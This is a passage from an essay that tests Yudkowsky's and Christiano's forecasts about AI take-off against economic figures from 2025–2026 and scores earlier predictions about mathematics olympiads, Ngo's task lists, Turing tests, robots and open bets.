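*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes the other common reply, that companies will go wherever the law allows their product. It argues that this happens less often than people expect, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and suppliers, and a cluster that regulation destroys in one country seldom reappears in another. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but according to the essay, their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. This describes China's early vaccines better than Russia's, which did about as well as the Western ones in its published trial, although outside scientists questioned the data. The essay accepts that AI differs from earlier technologies, because people can do the research remotely and copy the finished system as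 software.

Competition between countries affects which technology is sold first more than it affects world GDP. A better building law in one small country adds little to GDP worldwide, but a product can be sold if even one country allows it. A forecaster should therefore look for the most permissive place that has the necessary skills, which was Phoenix for driverless taxis and is probably China for a reactor. If construction takes six years, a project that already had its permits in 2026 could be selling electricity in 2032.

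Montana has already moved in this direction for drugs. In 2025, it passed a law that lets licensed clinics sell experimental treatments that have completed only phase 1 trials. On average, a drug finishes phase 1 about 59 months after work on it begins, so one started in January 2026 could be on sale there at the end of 2030, five years earlier than by the usual route. No plausible speed-up of FDA review could save that much time.

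However, most drugs that enter phase 2 go no further. The same problem is worse for treatments against ageing. In Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras with its own regulations, the start-up Minicircle has sold a gene therapy for about $25,000 that it hopes will extend healthy life, though nobody has shown that it does. Oskar put the probability that a therapy adding ten healthy years will go on sale before transformative AI at 45%, and Ines put it at 10%. Both figures are far too low if any clinic's claim to add ten years is enough to count. If the seller has to prove the ten years by waiting for them, a trial that began in 2026 could not finish before 2036.

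## Whether economic growth would show the change in advance

If laws and slow trials keep most AI products out of the economy, world output should keep growing at its usual pace until shortly before AI transforms the world. But growth should speed up for years beforehand if companies can sell enough useful AI along the way. In 2018 Christiano proposed a test to distinguish these two cases.

### Four years before one

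Christiano calls the take-off slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" (the wording AI Impacts quotes) before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects output to double in eight years before it first doubles in two.

If output grows at a rate of *g* a year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|
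| 3% | 23 |
| 9% | 8 |
| 19% | 4 |
| 41% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

World output has lately grown by about 3% a year. In the boom of the 1950s and 1960s it grew by about 5% a year, a rate that doubles output in 14 years. Christiano's "slow" take-off, in which output doubles in four years, would therefore be several times faster than any growth the world economy has had. The four-year doubling has to end before the first one-year doubling starts. Otherwise almost any take-off with a one-year doubling would count as slow, since output would also have doubled over the four years ending at the same moment.

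Growth of 19% a year would take much more than good chatbots. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the test in 2021, Yudkowsky asked how a general AI revolution could happen without overthrowing governments. Christiano named factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and thought the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. If he is right, many AI products will be in wide use before the transformation, probably including household robots and self-driving cars.

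A failed test would be much weaker evidence about which products are on sale. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a new pill with sales of $5 billion adds at most 0.004% to it. Companies could commercialise hundreds of such products without a visible change in GDP, because GDP mostly reflects how widely people use a technology and how much they pay for it.

### Growth that stays on its track

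Yudkowsky does not expect economic growth to show the change in advance. In a conversation with Ngo, he predicted that people would find clever uses for narrow AI and take their "trivial billion-dollar-payouts", while world GDP continued "largely undisturbed". Christiano's essay had described a fast take-off as growth jumping from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%, but Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected growth of around 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

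He thinks some quantities, including world GDP, return to their trend even when one of their parts changes suddenly. A better translation program, for example, doesn't remove the laws that stop people from working abroad. An AGI that built its own nanomachines could break the trend because it would not need the rest of the economy.

He could imagine exceptions. In one, a group uses fairly crude persuasive AI on Twitter to win voters over to open borders and house building. The resulting changes in the law could double world GDP in four years.

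Christiano suggested an easier milestone, a single year in which world output grows by 10%, and thought this very likely to happen "before doom". Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He thought such a year was possible under his model, but if AI had clearly caused the growth, he would feel fairly good about agreeing that Christiano's forecast was coming true. They never finalised a bet, partly because Yudkowsky could only win it at the end of the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast take-off about one chance in three.

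### A slow take-off with little warning

A short calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* suggests that growth would not be obviously extraordinary throughout a four-year doubling. It assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumptions that human output grows by 3% a year and is 100 when the first one-year doubling begins.

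| Years from the start of the one-year doubling | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 88.8 | 1.2 | 90.0 | 4% |
| −3 | 91.5 | 3.6 | 95.1 | 6% |
| −2 | 94.3 | 10.8 | 105.0 | 10% |
| −1 | 97.1 | 32.3 | 129.4 | 23% |
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 197 | 52% |
| +1 | 103 | 291 | 394 | 100% |

Output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, so this world passes Christiano's test. But most of that growth comes in the last year. Three years before the one-year doubling starts, growth is 6%, which observers might attribute to a good year. Growth reaches Christiano's 10% milestone two years before the doubling starts, which leaves enough time to bring software to market but not a new drug.

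Whether the world passes the test also depends heavily on how quickly AI output grows. If it quadrupled each year instead of tripling, total output would rise by only 67% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the world would fail. To pass, AI output would have to grow by a factor of less than about 3.2 each year. People would have much the same experience in either case, and could probably buy much the same things.

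### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts goods and services at the prices people pay, so a free chatbot adds nothing to it directly, however useful the chatbot is. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure the missing value by asking Americans how much money they would need to go without generative AI for a month. They estimated that users got about $97 billion a year in value beyond what they paid. People are not very good at answering such questions, but even if the estimate is right, the missing value is only about 0.3% of American GDP, which is too little to amount to an economic transformation yet.

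A different problem is that making some goods ever cheaper adds less and less to growth. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on things it can't affect, such as homes in cities that restrict building. If they keep buying the two in the same proportions, what used to cost 100 now costs 55, so their income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, their income buys about 2 times as much. The further thousandfold improvement adds little because people now spend almost all their money on the other half.

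Some products would matter a great deal but add little to output. GDP would include sales of a drug that halted Alzheimer's disease, but not the extra years in which patients recognised their families.

Statisticians also have to decide how much of a change in spending comes from a change in prices. In November 2026 the American government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, largely because of new figures for software prices (Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). AI is likely to make software prices even harder to measure.

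### Growth in late 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. The economy grew by about 1.1% in the quarter itself, and the annual rate is what that pace would add over a year. Even at that pace, output would take about 16 years to double.

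The economy probably won't keep growing at this pace. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites running estimates of about 2.9% for the following quarter. Growth over the year as a whole was also ordinary. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that even the first estimate of 3.4% was the fastest in a year. These figures imply that the economy grew by at most about 2.5% over the four quarters.

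Investment in AI accounts for some of this growth. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%. In 2025 this equipment made up roughly 2% of American GDP and software about 2.5%. At those shares, the two would have contributed about one percentage point of the 3.4% growth first reported. Not all of that investment is for AI, and many of the chips are imported, so their value is subtracted when GDP is calculated.

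Economists' estimates for 2025 varied widely depending on how they treated these imports and other side effects. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of that year, though he thought other industries would have grown more without the boom. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI investment contributed basically nothing to growth over the whole year.

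Neither figure measures what AI does once companies have built the data centres. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better guide to that. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI does not appear to explain the increase, because the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and the gain over the latest year, 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is no higher than the average since 2019.

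AI could still account for part of the growth. In early 2025 Alexander Bick and colleagues used a survey of workers to estimate that time saved by generative AI might have raised American productivity by about 1.1%, but workers may overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's trial did. New technologies can also lower measured productivity at first, while companies pay for training and reorganisation that bring no immediate sales.

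### Revenue, data centres and adoption

AI companies' sales have grown far faster than the economy. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, from September 2026, relies on unnamed sources, and reports six weeks earlier had put the figure at just over $40 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* covers the period up to the end of July. All of these figures are unaudited. They are also higher than a growing company's actual sales over the year, because annualised revenue is typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company whose sales triple smoothly over a year takes in about 60% of its final annualised figure during that year.

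At face value, the two companies' sales are about 0.1% of world output. If that share tripled every year, as in the table above, AI output would reach the first row around the start of 2029, and the first one-year doubling would begin around 2033. This is not a forecast, since sales rarely triple for so many years and revenue is only a rough proxy for output. But it shows why normal growth in 2026 is such weak evidence about Christiano's test. He also said that AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by redirecting money companies already spend on technology, so sales on today's scale need not come with any extra growth.

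Capital spending is larger. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The increase of about $315 billion adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point to world growth, less any part that only reflects higher prices. Imports don't need to be subtracted at the world level, since a chip that America buys from Taiwan counts as Taiwan's output.

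In 2021 Christiano expected AI investment to reach trillions of dollars before transformative AI, and thought AI revenue probably would too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Investment is now much closer to that level than most people would have guessed in 2021, but revenue would still have to grow at least sevenfold to reach one trillion. If it does, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about how much the world would let AI companies earn. He could still be right about how transformative AI arrives, because he also said that the dangerous system might be a "weird prototype off to one side" of an industry that already spends a trillion dollars.

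Firms' adoption of AI has been steady rather than explosive. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use AI in about 2031, which is roughly what forecasters of slow adoption would expect. The survey counts a café as a user if its owner drafted one email with a chatbot, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

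AI's effects should show up first in the software industry. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A simple bottleneck model gives the same result if coding is about 36% of the work of releasing software, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. AI helped people commercialise more software, but downloads did not rise to match the extra releases, so the 30% probably overstates the gain to the economy.

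### Companions and coding tools

Yudkowsky also told Ngo that nobody would take on the struggle of building houses when there were easier "$36 billion profits" to be made in AI companions. He told Christiano that companions might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a source of moral panic if the world lasted another ten years without AGI.

The analytics firm Appfigures has tracked app-store spending on both companion apps and ChatGPT, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The table also includes Anthropic's own figure for Claude Code, its coding tool.

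| Product | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion apps | App-store spending, January to June 2025 | $82 million |
| ChatGPT app | App-store spending, January to July 2025 | $1.35 billion |
| Claude Code | Annualised revenue, February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion |

People spent about 14 times as much per month on the ChatGPT app as on all the companion apps combined. This comparison leaves out companion services that charge through websites, and some people use ChatGPT as a companion. But in OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, only about 2% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection or part of games and role play. Appfigures expected companion apps to take in about $120 million in 2025. Their sales would have to roughly triple every year to reach $100 billion by 2031.

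Yudkowsky described the product well. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, an animated companion in the style of a Japanese cartoon. The moral panic also came, much sooner than the revenue. The panic left companions less free from regulation, since California passed rules for companion chatbots in 2025, partly because of concern about teenage suicides.

His broader claim, that AI companies would make money where regulators don't get in the way, has done much better, since coding tools and general assistants need no licence. He had told Christiano that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would choose "a relatively unregulated industry like Codex or anime waifus" (*waifu* is slang for a fictional girlfriend). Christiano had suggested that Codex might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double every year. At that pace, an industry that earned $10 million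 in 2022 would earn $160 million in 2026. Claude Code's sales alone were already running at more than fifteen times that rate in February.

Yudkowsky was less right to call these the "less real parts of the economy". He thought companions would not feed into mining or steel production, but sales of assistants and coding tools have encouraged companies to build enormous data centres and buy power equipment for them. The biggest profits so far have gone to Nvidia, which designs chips for others to manufacture and made more than $100 billion in the year to January 2026. Christiano had expected competitors to push down Nvidia's high prices. Housing has done badly, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, shrinking in six of the last seven quarters. Boston 25 News attributes this to high mortgage rates and Rainey to competition from data centres, so the decline is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view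 that the law is to blame.

### Which figures would separate the views

Everything measured by late 2026 fits both forecasts. Christiano's forecast allows for ordinary growth while AI is a tiny share of output, and Yudkowsky's allows for fast-growing sales in a few lightly regulated industries. The most useful future observation would be a year of roughly 10% world economic growth that clearly comes from AI, which the two nearly bet on.

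The best early test of Yudkowsky's forecast would be whether the AI industry becomes large while economic growth stays the same. In the table of tripling output, AI makes up about 4% of the total when growth reaches 6%. If AI companies were selling $5 trillion of services a year and the world economy were still growing by 3%, their products would mostly be replacing other output instead of adding to it. That would be a serious problem for Christiano's forecast, and people could see it before any catastrophe.

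Productivity in industries that make physical things might give an answer sooner. Christiano's list was mostly factories and equipment, while Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect there. The Tribune reports that manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 3.6% for nonfarm businesses as a whole. One quarter proves little, but several years of fast growth in factories and construction would be evidence against Yudkowsky's view well before world output doubled.

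GDP is least useful for testing the forecast that AI research will be automated first. People who expect this can agree with Yudkowsky that growth will look normal until late, without sharing his views on shallow thinking or bureaucracy. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2028 and AI sales had tripled every year until then, those sales would make up only about 1% of world output, and growth that year would be about 4%.

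## How forecasts of the order have turned out

It may take years to tell from world output who was right, but many forecasts about single tasks can already be checked. A forecaster can misjudge a task's difficulty, so that it is achieved much earlier or later than she expected. She can also get the order wrong, so that one task is achieved before another that she expected to come first. Errors of order matter more here, because someone who expects everything ten years too late can still be right about which products come first.

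### The two answers from 2017

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky quotes the panellist who named Winograd schemas and was confident that "we will not get 80, 90% on that regardless of the techniques people use". The forecast covered two years, ending around the start of 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71%. It was right, but only by about six months, because in July 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% by training a language model on a large new collection of similar puzzles. They doubted that this showed common sense, because such models scored at most 79% on the new puzzles, while people scored 94%.

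The other answer, "A robot puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them", was right by a much wider margin. In January 2026, seven years after the deadline, the American company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes, with nobody steering it. The video was the company's own demonstration in one kitchen.

Both panellists were trying to name a task that was not yet possible but soon would be. One task took two and a half years and the other took nine, so even experts who are right about a deadline may have little idea which of two tasks will be achieved first.

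### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which the world's best school pupils try to solve six problems. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how soon an AI would win a gold medal there. Christiano (2022) published both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 4% chance that, in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem". Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes his forecast for a gold medal as "Maybe I'll go 8%". Yudkowsky put more than 16% on "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

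In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had achieved a gold-level score on the International Math Olympiad. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The contest's own graders gave a Google DeepMind model the same score.

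Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better by a factor of only 16/8 = 2. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. Someone who had given his view 5%, as Shah did for a sudden jump in AI, should move to less than 10%, and would need more than four independent results of this strength to reach 50%. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

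Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal unlikely, and a forecast of 50% would have beaten them both. The result is also weak evidence about sudden jumps. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons, and guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability higher than 16%. Christiano wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the two sides of another bet had the same difficulty drawing conclusions from the result, and discussed how winning such bets could get people to update their views.

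The 4% forecast shows how much an outcome can depend on a forecast's exact terms. Christiano counted number 6 as the hardest problem unless it was about algebra and number 3 was about combinatorics, in which case he counted number 3. That exception applied in 2024. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved number 6, which only five contestants managed, but failed number 3. It also took up to three days, far over the time limit. In 2025 no model solved number 6, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, so the 4% event never happened.

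The method that won the gold medal was also unexpected. A former medallist who had helped to choose problems for a similar contest expected specialised programs to do well by turning geometry into algebra and working through the calculations. He thought such a program could have scored 35 points in 2015 while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest problem. Wei said that OpenAI's model had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

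### Mathematics after the gold medal

In September 2021 Ngo told Yudkowsky he predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He expected mathematics to need new techniques, but a smaller change than Go had needed after chess.

Progress after the Olympiad was very fast. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 is meant to be as hard as research. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the collection in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43.

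Even sceptics of AI had expected some of this. *A Bear Case* predicted that AI would probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was several months too early. It doubted that AI would solve mathematics in general, and added that if AI did, the essay's other forecasts might be invalid.

Models were soon working on open problems too. In July 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on the reaction to an AI solution of the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI used an early version of Astra on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI says each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison points out that the company didn't say how many other problems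 it had tried. If it spent $2,000 on each of 1,000 problems and solved ten, each solution really cost $200,000.

In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Fortune (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several AI models to reach a strikingly similar solution to part of the problem. They had not proved the whole, and they had started from an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered.

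In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even a Lean proof only shows that the formal statement is true, so somebody still has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim. The Navier–Stokes prize also requires publication and then a wait of at least two years.

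Ngo was right that AI would become good at mathematics early. Nobody can yet judge whether it does mathematics "shallowly", because there is no agreed measure of depth. The models' part in Buckmaster and Alpöge's work looks shallow, since people supplied the approach and the models carried it out. But Yudkowsky had imagined a narrow system that memorises proof patterns through self-play, while Astra is a general model that also writes software and attacks computer networks. This fits his claim that an AI good enough at one hard thing will be good at many others.

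Christiano's view also did fairly well. He and Yudkowsky had argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from perhaps a quarter of the data that earlier methods needed. Yudkowsky thought such a jump might falsify Christiano's view, but Christiano replied that few people had been working on the problem. The argument led them to a test, and in November 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded" would seriously challenge his view. The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 came mostly from some of the richest companies in the world, which were all competing in the field.

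### Science papers and open-ended research

In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined reading that GPT-4 had started producing "totally reasonable science papers that are actually correct", and was "pretty sure that exact thing doesn't happen". He was right. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and wrote fluent papers with invented references. He said "largely 'nope'" about GPT-5, which was also mostly right. GPT-5, released in August 2025, helped researchers with parts of their papers but seldom did whole projects by itself. OpenAI had also given it a good deal of training in step-by-step reasoning, whereas Yudkowsky had assumed it would just be a larger GPT-3.

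Yudkowsky also forecast, less confidently, that over the next five years nobody would get correct science papers out of shallow systems by any method. The five years ended in September 2026. By then, AI had produced correct new proofs, though Yudkowsky considered mathematics shallower than science. In biology, Claude agents had helped to find a new enzyme system, but people had chosen where to look and done the laboratory work. If mathematics is excluded, the forecast was just about right on a strict reading.

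In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at a machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. This does not settle whether AI can do science, because Yudkowsky had already said that passing peer review doesn't require doing any.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, Yudkowsky would have predicted this pattern, in which AI does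 the shallow and medium steps of science well but fails at the deep ones.

### Ngo's lists for the end of 2025

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) listed things he thought neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025, and things the best humans would still do better. The table scores the forecasts with a fairly clear outcome.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Verdict |
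|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Mostly right |
| AI beats anyone at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes | Wrong |
| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Wrong, unless people may join the clips |
| 5% of American adults report several romantic or sexual interactions with an AI | Probably right |
| Humans still better at writing novels | Right |
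| Humans still better at pursuing a plan over several days | Right |
| Humans still better at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems | Right |
| Humans still better at typical manual labour | Right |

On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the best models scored about 66% in late 2025, compared with 72% for people. The forecast about romance is harder to judge. In an American survey published in early 2025, 19% of adults said they had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, but the survey didn't measure how many had done so more than once.

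Ngo's list of what AI would do has six more items that have no agreed test, such as "Do better than most peer reviewers" and writing better plans than any human. He gave every item more than a 50% chance and said he mostly expected these things about nine months sooner, so he should have expected more than half of them to come true. Two of the four in the table roughly did, which is slightly worse, but four items are too few to show much. Every item on his list of what AI would *not* do was right, although the one about theorems was out of date within months.

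This last item may turn out to have the order wrong. Ngo expected AI to master every ten-minute office task before it overtook people at proving new theorems. By October 2026, AI was proving hundreds of theorems, but nobody had shown that it could beat everyone at every ten-minute office task.

Ngo based the lists on the idea that AI would master short tasks before long ones. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most experts who have time *t* on most intellectual tasks. In 2023 he thought that AI had reached one second, and guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that growth would speed up, and that AI would do everything on the second list by the end of 2027, except possibly manual labour. METR measures something similar: the length of software task that a model completes half the time. This rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours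 for Mythos Preview three years later. That is an increase of more than 270 times, compared with 100 times at Ngo's rate. METR's tasks are much narrower than Ngo's, but the comparison favours Kokotajlo. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 90% chance that agents would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by March 2027, and agents did so about a year early.

### The Turing test by Ngo's measures

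Ngo's three measures were the judge's competence, the competence of the people the machine imitates, and how many hours the judge spends preparing. *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for human 67% of the time. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter version, in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at once for five minutes and then said which was which. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36% of the time without those instructions.

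This was an easy test by Ngo's measures. The judges and the people they compared the machine with were students and paid online participants, and none of them had to prepare. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's words into questions, fooled the judges 23% of the time.

The experiments confirm Yudkowsky's guess that AI might pass restricted versions before the end. They did not cover the unrestricted test, which he thought would need an AGI. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on a harder version. Each of three judges will interview every candidate for two hours, and Kurzweil wins if a machine passes by 2029.

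### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. In the 2016 survey, which Grace's paper is based on, researchers estimated when AI would have an even chance of doing each of 32 specific tasks and some whole jobs. The table gives seven of the median estimates.

| Task or job | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Robots still slower in early 2026 |
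| Translate about as well as an amateur | 2024 | Done by about 2023 |
| Write a high-school essay that gets a good grade | 2026 | Done by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | First driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2049 | Not yet |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Probably done in 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | About 2060 | Partly done in 2026 |

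The researchers misjudged the difficulty of language by only a few years, but they got the order of mathematics and laundry wrong. They expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam students, but AI seems to have done the mathematics first. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student got 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, but other systems also did very well on the December 2025 exam within days of it being held.

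OpenAI's model proved hundreds of results, but the survey question in the table's last row also requires an AI to choose its own theorems and to do this routinely.

Surveys of this kind remain very sensitive to wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, and that people could fully automate every *occupation* by 2116. This 69-year gap is slightly smaller than in 2016. A year earlier the dates were 2060 and 2164, so the date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations 48. The discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* cites 2116, but the same survey could also be cited for the earlier date of 2047. Respondents' answers also implied later dates when they were asked for the probability by a given year than when they were asked for the year that matched a given probability.

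### Cars and household robots

Yudkowsky made the same kind of mistake about cars as the researchers made about laundry, but in the other direction. In September 2021 he expected the world to end before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Waymo had opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix 11 months earlier, so he was already wrong if a paid service in one district counts. The forecast is still open if the car has to be able to drive anywhere.

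That month, in a conversation that included Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he also compared GPT-3 to "a self-driving car that does great at 99% of the road situations" and called it "economically almost worthless". He thought such cars could work in new cities with fenced roads, if people were allowed to build them. Waymo took the simpler approach of mapping parts of existing cities and keeping its cars inside them, which was enough to win paying passengers. GPT-3's successors found customers in much the same way, by doing the parts of a programmer's work that they could do and leaving the rest to the programmer.

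Household robots have been slower. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records a prediction by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of today's AI, that domestic robots such as Tesla's Optimus and Figure's would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* lists two demonstrations in February 2025 alone, including one of Figure robots that could pick up objects they had not seen before.

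A few products did go on sale. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried one, it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher while a person controlled it remotely. In early 2026, Weave Robotics started selling a robot in the San Francisco area that folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes, with occasional remote help. Both robots literally fit the description "mostly human plus one thing", because they have relied on people to help operate them. Marcus's forecast looks right so far, though "very little" is imprecise. Ines and Oskar both put a robot that empties any dishwasher at the bottom of their ranking and gave it at least 96%, so they may also have got the order wrong.

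### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the most carefully worded bet still open. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
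- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Brundage can win even if AI fails two tasks, so AI must do at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, even if it does all the others. The bet allows roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task. It leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Marcus and Brundage didn't want it to depend on hardware.

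Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000. Taken as an ordinary bet, this makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%. If Brundage wins, he will have given the outcome at least five times the probability that the crowd did. If he loses, the crowd will have given it at least nine times the probability that he did. Either result will be much stronger evidence than the Olympiad was, but about Brundage's judgement of AI rather than about sudden jumps.

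In 2025 Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged the prediction correct, and thought AI could perhaps do the reading task. The mathematical task looks much closer since OpenAI published many Lean proofs, but an AI that can formalise its own proofs may not be able to formalise other people's, and the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

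Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 in her collection had overestimated AI, and warned that people who publish such forecasts tend to be optimists. One forecast was a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a million-dollar mathematics problem in 2025. This didn't happen, but if the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, the forecast was only nine months too early.

### Wording a forecast that can be scored

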